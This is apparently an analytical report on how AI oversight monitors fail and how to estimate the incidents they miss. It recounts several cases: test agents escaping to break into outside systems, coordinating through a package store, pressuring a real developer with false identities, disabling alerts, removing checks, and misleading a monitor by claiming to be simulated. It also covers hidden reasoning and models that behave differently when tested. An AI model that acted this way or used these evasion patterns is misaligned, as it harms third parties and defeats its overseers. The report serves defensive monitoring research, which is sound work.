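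High agreement doesn't make a code correct. If a news article gives the wrong cause, two careful coders will probably both repeat it.

### One root cause or several

Assigning each incident one root cause makes incidents easier to count. The categories' shares add up to 100%, each incident can go to one team for repair, and managers can see which kind of failure happens most often. This method works best when the people classifying incidents have inside information. For example, in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures in services that run AI models by whether the cause was infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or an operational mistake.

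When engineers coded 31 of the failures again, they chose the same category about 90% of the time, with a reported kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). That kappa is slightly too high for 90% agreement, because with four categories and a similar mix of codes each time, chance agreement would be at least 25% and kappa at most 0.87. Agreement was still high, probably partly because the engineers had tested and refined written rules before coding the full set.

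The main objection to recording only one cause per incident is that many incidents would not have happened without several things going wrong. Customers at Rite Aid suffered because the software made false matches, the company did not measure the software's errors, and staff acted on the alerts. Fixing any one of these could have prevented some of the harm. If a coder records only "AI bias", the management failures disappear from the data. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* often lists missing fail-safe measures as a secondary cause alongside AI bias, and many of those entries would disappear too.

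The first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor classified had an average of 3.78 technical failure causes each, and GMF doesn't count organisational causes. Many of the technical causes were only inferred, so the average partly reflects how many possible causes a coder could think of. But a single-cause scheme would have forced the coder to pick one, often with little evidence.

When coders can list many causes for an incident, almost any background condition can count as a contributing cause, and a thorough coder will list more of them than a hurried one. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI security incidents with as many labels as they thought applied. Overlap, measured as the number of labels two coders shared divided by the number that either had used, averaged 0.71 between people and about 0.55 between ChatGPT and people. The widest disagreements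 were about harm, where two of the people had less expertise than the third.

Recording several causes seems better for public incident reports, as long as each has a defined role. Dividing causes into a fault, a trigger and a failure to contain, which helps explain the false missile warnings, would also work here. At Rite Aid, the fault was software that made too many false matches, and a typical trigger was a customer who resembled someone on the watchlist. The failure to contain was the instruction to act on alerts without adequate checks. Reports should also mark each cause as known or suspected.

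Analysts who need shares that add up to 100% can then choose each incident's main cause by a written rule, such as picking the cause that the operator could most easily have fixed. For Rite Aid, that would probably be the instruction to staff.

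## How AI monitoring itself fails: broken components, unfamiliar inputs and tests

AI monitors fail for some of the same reasons as missile warning systems, but the best-documented failures of AI monitoring in 2026 were misses rather than false alarms. The missile record of 1977 to 1983 contains only false alarms, because there were no attacks to miss.

The three causes of the false missile warnings also apply to AI monitoring, with some changes. The equivalent of a broken part is a monitor that is off, lacks data or can't deliver an alarm. Unfamiliar inputs, such as harmless work that resembles an attack, take the place of sunlight and falling rockets. Tests still set off false alarms, but people and monitors can also mistake a real incident for a test. A monitored AI system may also deliberately evade its monitor, which has no counterpart in the accidental missile warnings.

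### The coverage gap behind the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents rather than on research work such as tests and training. It had also turned off the safeguards that block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. That goal is a reason to turn off a filter that blocks actions, but a monitor that only raises alarms would not have affected the scores.

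Other signals did reach OpenAI. The agents all had access to Artifactory, a store of software packages, and used it to leave each other notes and reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the notes were |
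| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alarm sounded after Artifactory stopped working | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
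| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alarm of 27 June was correct, since agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. The responders correctly traced it to a hacking test, but hacking is expected in such a test, which probably made the alarm seem harmless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the decision not to stop the test. Two weeks after that decision, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

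The discovery in July was partly luck. The 19 July alarm was about activity on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders connected the two when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

The fault was the gap in coverage, the trigger was the agents' escape, and the containment failure was the decision to let the test continue. Extending the monitors seems worthwhile, because OpenAI's later replay suggests that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

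### How partial coverage lowers recall

If a monitor examines a share c of all activity and catches a share r of the incidents in it, its overall recall is c × r, provided that incidents are equally common in the activity it doesn't examine. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running GPT-5.5 or a more powerful model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the monitoring caught, for illustration, 90% of the incidents in eligible traffic, overall recall would be 68% to 85%.

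The real figure could be much lower, because incidents may be concentrated where monitoring is absent. Cybersecurity tests give agents hacking tasks, often with the usual safeguards turned off, and Anthropic's four known incidents of unauthorised access happened in such tests. Victims may not notice either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

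Monitors can miss even the traffic they are meant to review. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, not when the agent condensed its earlier work to save space, so a long task could continue unchecked. Comparing the amount of text that agents produce with the amount that monitors read would reveal such gaps.

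### Alarms that don't reach anyone

A monitor can flag an incident correctly and still fail because nobody sees the alarm in time. In its August report, OpenAI described round-the-clock paging for the most severe alarms. By late October, according to Diario TI, only alarms from frontier training runs could page someone at any hour. Other alerts went out during working hours, and OpenAI had turned off paging for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms. A high false positive rate can therefore lead indirectly to missed incidents.

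The Hugging Face incident shows how much harm such a delay could allow. Agents ran their first confirmed command on the company's servers on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Answering an alarm on Monday morning would have been too late to prevent this. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that automatically pauses an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alarm within 30 minutes. False alarms would then do more harm, because each one that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt legitimate work.

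The monitored agent can also disable alerts by mistake. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this instruction to cover monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The misunderstanding triggered the failure, but the underlying fault was that the agent had permission to turn the alerts off.

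If a monitor sends a message only when it flags something, its operators can't tell from silence whether it is broken or has nothing to report. One remedy is a *heartbeat*, a regular message whose absence raises an alarm. NORAD's filler messages served this purpose.

### Harmless work that looks like misconduct

An unfamiliar input can mislead a monitor whose parts all work, as sunlight misled the Soviet satellites. Security work is a common example because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 6.7% of harmless short questions about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

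The overall false positive rate can therefore change even if the monitor stays the same. If 1% of short prompts were harmless security questions and the rest were ordinary, the probe would flag 0.76% of them. If the share of security questions rose to 20%, it would flag 1.9%, about two and a half times as many. These shares are illustrative, but a new customer or research project could easily cause such a shift. Someone watching only the total number of alarms might think misconduct had increased.

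Anthropic leaves its cyber classifiers out of hacking tests because they flag so much. When it later ran them on the transcripts of three real incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the models had reached the internet. The classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but the test instructions alone triggered them, so they would probably have stopped harmless runs of the same tests too. If a classifier flags every hacking exercise, a flag is no evidence that a particular exercise has gone wrong.

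A more useful monitor for these tests would flag actions outside the permitted scope, such as an attack on someone else's server, but not an attack on the practice target. The tester would have to specify which systems are in scope, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents did so.

### Monitors that lose accuracy on new cases

Anthropic also tested two other monitors on these incidents. One is Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which can block an action before it happens. The other is the offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards. It mainly looks for sabotage, but Anthropic also designed it to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

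| Model and incident | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
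| An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts | 7% | Caught the incident, probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The 7% block rate may be so low because the research model's work looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. Claude Code asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row. If blocks were independent, the chance of three consecutive actions all being blocked would be 29% (0.66³) in the Mythos 5 incident and 0.03% (0.07³) for the research model. Blocks probably come in clusters, which would make 0.03% too low, but a user could still have waited a long time for a warning.

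Each monitor did well on an incident that the other handled badly, so running both could have helped. The results also show that a monitor's performance on one attack can be a poor guide to its performance on another. The percentages are not estimates of recall, because there were only three incidents, all from tests by the same outside company.

New kinds of models also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved in ways existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, then added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. If so, developers should expect a monitor to be least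 reliable soon after a new model or use is introduced, much as missile sensors seem to have been when they were new.

### Reasoning that misleads the monitor

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can be very informative because models often state their intentions openly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that wrote "Let's hack" when planning to subvert a task.

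In the Mythos 5 incident, however, access to the model's reasoning made the monitor much worse. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, so the offline monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. Without a comparison on harmless tests, it is unclear how many extra false alarms this change would cause.

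Removing the reasoning would not always help, because the research model's reasoning contained the clearest evidence of harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate anything either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

Models' written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. In the 2025 research, penalising models for undesirable reasoning led them to hide their intentions but did not stop most of the misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore does not change a model's training reward when its monitors flag a training example.

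Missile warning had no similar problem, because the clouds and rocket bodies that produced misleading signals did not also supply an explanation that an officer might believe.

### Real incidents mistaken for tests

On 25 July 2026, an AI agent began taking unauthorised actions at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A security alarm sounded on 28 July, when data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour.

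AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

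iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably real. The agent still seems to have concluded that the real developers were part of the test. A monitor that accepted this conclusion would have dismissed a real attack as part of the exercise.

Incidents were common in this test, occurring in 8% of all runs. Nine of the 10 incidents involved Mythos 5, a rate of 21% over its 43 runs, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. A simple 95% interval for the Mythos 5 rate is about 10% to 36%, but it is too narrow because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. With a base rate of 8%, even a crude monitor that caught 90% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 45%. The usual concern that incidents are rare is therefore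 a weak argument against monitoring such tests, provided the monitor can tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

AISI had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran. It caught the incident because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The 27 June and 19 July alarms at OpenAI also came from general security tools. These tools can detect a suspicious connection even if the agent describes its surroundings as simulated.

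Responders can deal with the opposite error, in which an authorised exercise sets off an alarm, more easily if they have a list of current tests. NORAD's advance notice helped in this way in March 1980. But responders should not close a case just because the activity matches a listed test. The scan of 27 June also came from a known test, so they still have to check whether the activity has stayed within its permitted limits.

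### Behaviour in tests and in production

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an error rate measured in tests may not apply to ordinary use (*production*). In its December 2026 post, OpenAI reports a case in which models that often reason about how a test works (which it calls *metagaming*) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of the obvious worry, that models will behave better when they think someone is checking. What a model thinks a test is measuring may partly explain the gap.

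Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong level of misbehaviour for some of them.

The instructions and software around a model can also affect its behavior. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products.

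A difference of that size would greatly change a monitor's precision. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 10% of test sessions contain misconduct, 99% of its alarms in tests are real. If only 0.1% of production sessions contain misconduct, 47% of its alarms in production are real. Recall could also change if misconduct takes a different form in production, and that change would be harder to detect. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on varied real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

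More realistic tests should narrow the gap. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them, while another model simulates the results of any tools they use. Mistakes in the simulation can still reveal to a model that it is being tested, and newer models are better at spotting them, so scenarios may need replacing as models improve.

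### Causes, errors and remedies

One incident can belong in several rows of this table. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a monitor was off and people mistook a real incident for a test.

| Cause | Typical error | How it shows in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor off or not covering some work | Miss | No reviews from a workload that is running; outsiders or other tools find the incident | Compare the list of active workloads with the list of monitored ones |
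| Missing data | Miss | Agents produce more text than the monitor reads | Reconcile the two amounts; review long tasks at fixed intervals |
| Alarm not delivered | Late detection or miss | Long delays between alarm and response; missing heartbeats | Keep alerts outside the agent's control; pause the activity if nobody responds |
| Harmless work that resembles misconduct | False alarm | Flags cluster in one team or type of task | Tell the monitor what is in scope; measure error rates for each type of work |
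| New model or kind of traffic | False alarm or miss | Flag rates change although the monitor has not | Test the monitor on the new traffic before relying on it |
| Misleading or uninformative reasoning | Miss | Flag rates differ sharply with and without the reasoning | Review both versions and check them against network records |
| Test mistaken for an incident | False alarm | Flags coincide with scheduled tests | Give responders a list of current tests and their limits |
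| Incident mistaken for a test | Miss, or a correct alarm that someone dismisses | A test system connects to outside systems that are not in scope | Check where the activity went, even when its source is a known test |
| Different behaviour in tests and production | Wrong estimates of precision and recall | Misconduct rates differ between comparable tests and real use | Make tests more realistic and compare them with production |

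## Estimating misses from samples of ordinary traffic

Reviewing every alarm gives a monitor's precision but not its recall, which also depends on the incidents that raised no alarm. The most direct way to estimate how many of these there are is to read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 2,000, of which 100 contain an incident, so its precision is 5%. (These numbers, and the examples that build on them, are illustrative.) Reviewers then read 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts and find no incidents. By the rule of three, up to 3/5,000 of the unflagged transcripts, or 0.06%, could contain one. The monitor may have missed as many as about 600 incidents, and its recall could be as low as 100/700, or 14%.

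If reviewers read 5% of the unflagged transcripts (49,900) and found no incidents, the limit would fall to about 60 missed incidents, so recall would be at least 100/160, or 62%. In general, if they read a share s of the unflagged transcripts and find none, the limit is about 3/s missed incidents, however much traffic there is.

| Share of unflagged transcripts read | Number read | Most incidents missed | Lowest recall |
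|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 600 | 14% |
| 5% | 49,900 | 60 | 62% |
| 10% | 99,800 | 30 | 77% |
| 27% | 269,000 | 11 | 90% |

The rule slightly overstates the limit when the sample is a large part of the whole, but showing high recall this way still requires reading many transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, 20 people would need about 52 working days to read the 5% sample.

Sampling over a longer period helps. If the monitor catches 1,000 incidents in ten days, and a 5% sample over the same ten days finds none, the limit is still 60 missed incidents, so recall is at least 94%. But that figure is an average over the ten days, so recall could still have dropped suddenly on the last day, when a new model arrived.

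If the sample contains incidents, each one stands for 1/s missed incidents. Two incidents in a 5% sample suggest 40 misses and a recall of 71%. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, which means 5 to 144 misses and a recall of 41% to 95%.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on transcripts that scored just below the threshold, where the monitor was almost suspicious enough to raise an alarm. To get an unbiased estimate, they have to give each incident they find a weight that reflects how likely they were to select it:

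estimated misses = sum of 1/sᵢ over the incidents found

Here sᵢ is the probability of selecting transcript i. An incident from a group sampled at 20% counts as five, and one from a group sampled at 0.1% counts as 1,000.

Suppose the monitor missed 50 incidents, with 40 among the 20,000 transcripts just below the threshold and 10 among the remaining 978,000. The table compares three ways to allocate 5,000 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total of 50.

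| Plan | Reviews near the threshold | Reviews elsewhere | Average number of misses found | Standard error | Most low-scoring misses if the sample finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 100 | 4,900 | 0.25 | 100 | 600 |
| Mostly near the threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 2,900 |
| Square-root rule | 1,100 | 3,900 | 2.3 | 56 | 750 |

The second plan finds about 30 times as many misses as uniform sampling, which makes it the best choice for someone who wants examples to learn from. But its estimate of the total is no more accurate. The estimate usually comes out near 40, because the sample almost never includes one of the 10 low-scoring incidents. About one sample in 100 does include one, which raises the estimate by 978.

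The third plan sets each group's sampling rate in proportion to the square root of its incident rate, which minimises the standard error for rare events. The operator has to guess the incident rates in advance, but even with a rough guess this plan can do better than the other two.

Sampling near the threshold misses incidents that score very low. A monitor that treats an agent's claim to be in a simulation as true may find nothing suspicious, as apparently happened when Anthropic's offline monitor was run on the Mythos 5 transcripts. To guard against this, an operator can keep a minimum sampling rate for all traffic and sample more heavily from traffic with warning signs that don't depend on the monitor's score, such as connections to outside servers.

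OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations that are especially worth evaluating. This targeting can find more failures per review, but the developer can estimate a failure rate from the results only if they know the probability of selecting each conversation.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call the test's recall its *sensitivity*. Its *specificity* is the share of healthy people who test negative, which is one minus the false positive rate.

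If a share t of the sampled transcripts contain incidents, the share that reviewers judge bad is

judged rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the *Rogan-Gladen formula*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

t = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers judge 0.15% of a sample bad and have a sensitivity of 90%. If their specificity is 99.9%, the true rate is 0.0005/0.899, or 0.056%. If it is 99.95%, the true rate is 0.001/0.8995, or 0.11%. One fewer mistake per 2,000 harmless transcripts therefore doubles the calculated rate.

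In the sample of 49,900 transcripts, reviewers judge about 75 bad. If their specificity is 99.9%, about 50 of those judgements are wrong and 25 are right, which implies about 560 missed incidents across all the unflagged transcripts and a recall of 15%. If their specificity is 99.95%, about 25 are wrong and 50 are right, which implies about 1,110 missed incidents and a recall of 8%.

Measuring specificity this precisely is difficult. Even to show that it is at least 99.95%, a tester would have to judge about 6,000 harmless transcripts without a mistake. It is much easier to have a more careful reviewer recheck the 75 transcripts. If the recheck removes all the wrong judgements, specificity is effectively 100%, and the formula reduces to the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity.

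The formula can also produce a negative estimate. If reviewers with a specificity of 99.9% judged only 0.08% of the sample bad, the estimated true rate would be −0.02%. Either the reviewers made unusually few mistakes by chance or the assumed specificity was too low. Analysts usually report zero then, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is more informative.

Rechecking only the transcripts judged bad can't recover incidents that the first reviewers missed. If reviewers find no incidents in a 5% sample, up to 60 incidents could have been missed overall, assuming the reviewers catch every incident they see. That limit rises to 67 if they catch 90%. If they overlook 30%, as people did with rare targets in some experiments, it rises to 86, and the lowest possible recall is 54%, compared with 62% for perfect reviewers.

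The estimate depends on how sensitive reviewers are to incidents that the monitor missed. This may be much lower than their sensitivity to incidents in general, because whatever hid an incident from the monitor can also hide it from a reviewer. If reviewers recognised only one in ten of the missed incidents, finding none in a 5% sample would still allow for up to about 600 misses, the same limit as finding none in a perfect review of 5,000 transcripts.

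### OpenAI's random 5% and traffic audits

The random 5% of activity that OpenAI's probes let through and its AI reviewer then examines is a sample of this kind. Diario TI dates OpenAI's description of the practice to October 2026.

If the sample for some period contains no incidents and the reviewer is reliable, the probes missed at most about 60 pieces of activity that contained an incident. The sample is more likely to include part of a long incident than part of a short one. If an incident consists of ten pieces of activity and OpenAI samples each independently, the chance of selecting at least one is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But this helps only if the reviewer can recognise the incident from the piece it receives.

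The sample can't reveal incidents that both the probes and the reviewer would miss, and it doesn't cover the traffic that skips the probes. To estimate the reviewer's misses, OpenAI would need to have people or the investigative agent check a random sample of the activity that the reviewer cleared.

OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic as a separate check, alongside tests on recorded incidents and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. The audits don't appear to have produced a reliable estimate of recall, since OpenAI says it can't yet measure its miss rate confidently.

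Even a good estimate from internal traffic might not apply to other traffic. In its December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI cautions that internal use reflects how its researchers work, and that rare failures may take a long time to detect. Users and tasks can change during that time, which makes it harder to compare one model with the next.

### Finding unknown failures from users' reactions

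A reviewer who reads a random transcript must know what counts as a failure. In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to find kinds of failure nobody had thought to look for. Sheahan had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for signs that the user was becoming upset or discouraged. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar cases to find patterns.

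In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows without asking or making a backup, and the user lost data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. A reviewer looking only at ChatGPT's first answer could easily have missed both failures.

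Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. They are a useful place to look, but most violations could still be elsewhere. If moods worsened in 20% of conversations (an illustrative share), those conversations would contain a third of all violations.

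The method also depends on the failure affecting the user. If an agent breaks into someone else's server to finish a task, the user may be happy with the result. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message requesting a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The models detected this only because the user's messages to the intended recipient described distress, and Sheahan calls the detection fortunate.

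Some evidence suggests that the models' judgements are sound. Without being told what to expect, they reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o1. But the test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, so precision in ordinary use would probably be lower.

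### Estimating the risk of behaviour nobody has seen

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. If 1,000,000 sessions pass without a particular kind of incident, its true rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 incidents in a billion sessions.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a rare behaviour without finding an input that causes it. This could help with a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Testers might never see it fail to recognise a test and misbehave, but the small chance of this could still be far higher than a harmless model's chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, so even a rough estimate might distinguish the two.

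In one example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a model to be active at once. If each is independently active on one input in 100, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. As with combinations of detectors, this estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one input in a million activated all 20 together, the probability would be at least 10⁻⁶.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach against *importance sampling*, which deliberately searches for inputs that cause the behaviour. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, q(x), that makes the behaviour more common, and corrects for this by giving each input that causes it a weight of

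p(x) / q(x)

If the tester makes an input 1,000 times more common than usual, that input gets a weight of one thousandth. The average weight, counting inputs that don't cause the behaviour as zero, estimates the behaviour's true probability. Weighted sampling near a threshold uses the same principle.

The target behaviour was simply a small language model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton used three models and eight kinds of random input, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran it on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

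Importance sampling performed best. The second-best method splits the model's internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, but it barely improved on guessing a constant.

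Importance sampling can fail completely if the search never finds a suitable input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling's estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities before scoring them, which removed the zeros. A developer couldn't do this for a real risk, because the true probability would be unknown.

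Parulekar and Liu tested another method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if an event takes eight steps and each has a 10% chance given the one before, the event has a probability of one in 100 million. This method had less bias than the recombination method and usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate.

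Even the "true" values in these tests are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about four times in 4.3 billion trials, and a count of four is consistent with any probability from about 0.25 to 2.4 in a billion.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a later project that the center funded, beat ordinary random sampling without using any samples. But the project studied simple networks with random weights, and the structure that training creates may make the problem much harder.

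### Rare outputs from the same request

A chatbot can also give a harmful answer to a request that it normally refuses, because it chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

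An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and over so many answers even a tiny false positive rate matters. If the judge marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The Olmo result suggests that the judge's false positive rate was at most about one in 50,000 on that model's answers. If the rate was similar for Llama, false positives can't explain most of its 74.0%.

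To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then used importance weights to estimate how often the original model would give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But small, innocent changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones.

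*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to events as rare as one in a billion. Its method changes the model's weights to make the event more common and doesn't need an example of the event to start from. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included.

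The estimates were still rough. Each estimate for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, used 128 samples. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of these estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method on bigger models would take too much computing.

A modified model may also produce one version of the event very often and another hardly ever. The estimate is then usually too low, but occasionally far too high because the neglected version appears and is given an enormous weight. Someone who samples mostly near a monitor's threshold has the same problem with the 10 low-scoring incidents.

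### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Another approach extrapolates from the requests most likely to cause the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer to it shows the behaviour. Some requests have a higher probability than others even if no test answer shows the behaviour, and the highest probability rises predictably as the number of requests grows.

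Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by about the same factor. For example, if one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%, −ln Q(n) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, about two-thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same factor again gives 3.1 at n = 10,000, or a probability of 4.6%, and then 2.0 at n = 100,000, or 13%.

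The method fits a line to the ten riskiest test requests. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether Claude models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader test of forecasts for the riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests.

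The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, an assumption attackers can easily break by changing tactics. Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer or keyword, although many other answers could be just as dangerous. Angell and colleagues applied a similar forecast to estimates that count any answer their judge classifies as harmful, and found that it accurately predicted average and worst-case risk on new requests.

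### From a probability to a miss rate

In principle, a developer could use these estimates to calculate a monitor's recall. If a model has a two-in-10,000 chance of causing an incident in each session, 1,000,000 sessions should produce about 200 incidents. A monitor that caught 100 of them would have a recall of about 50%.

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is too rough for measuring recall. If a monitor caught 100 incidents and the estimated total is 200, the true total could be anywhere from 20, which is fewer than the monitor caught, to 2,000, which would make recall 5%. An estimate this rough could still be very useful for deciding whether a risk is closer to one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

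The methods also require a precise definition of the behaviour and, in most cases, a way to calculate how likely the model was to produce each output. That is much harder for an agent that works for hours with outside tools than for a model that produces one token.

Developers can also search for rare failures without estimating how common they are. OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to vary a model's tasks and surroundings and see what makes it misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing records to replace lost data.

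Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may find behaviour too rare to matter in practice. Wu and Hilton note that any search method can also produce a probability estimate if the tester can calculate the importance weights. This would be difficult for an auditor that keeps changing its approach in response to what the model does. The failures it finds are still useful as known incidents for testing a monitor.

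## Testing monitors with planted and replayed incidents

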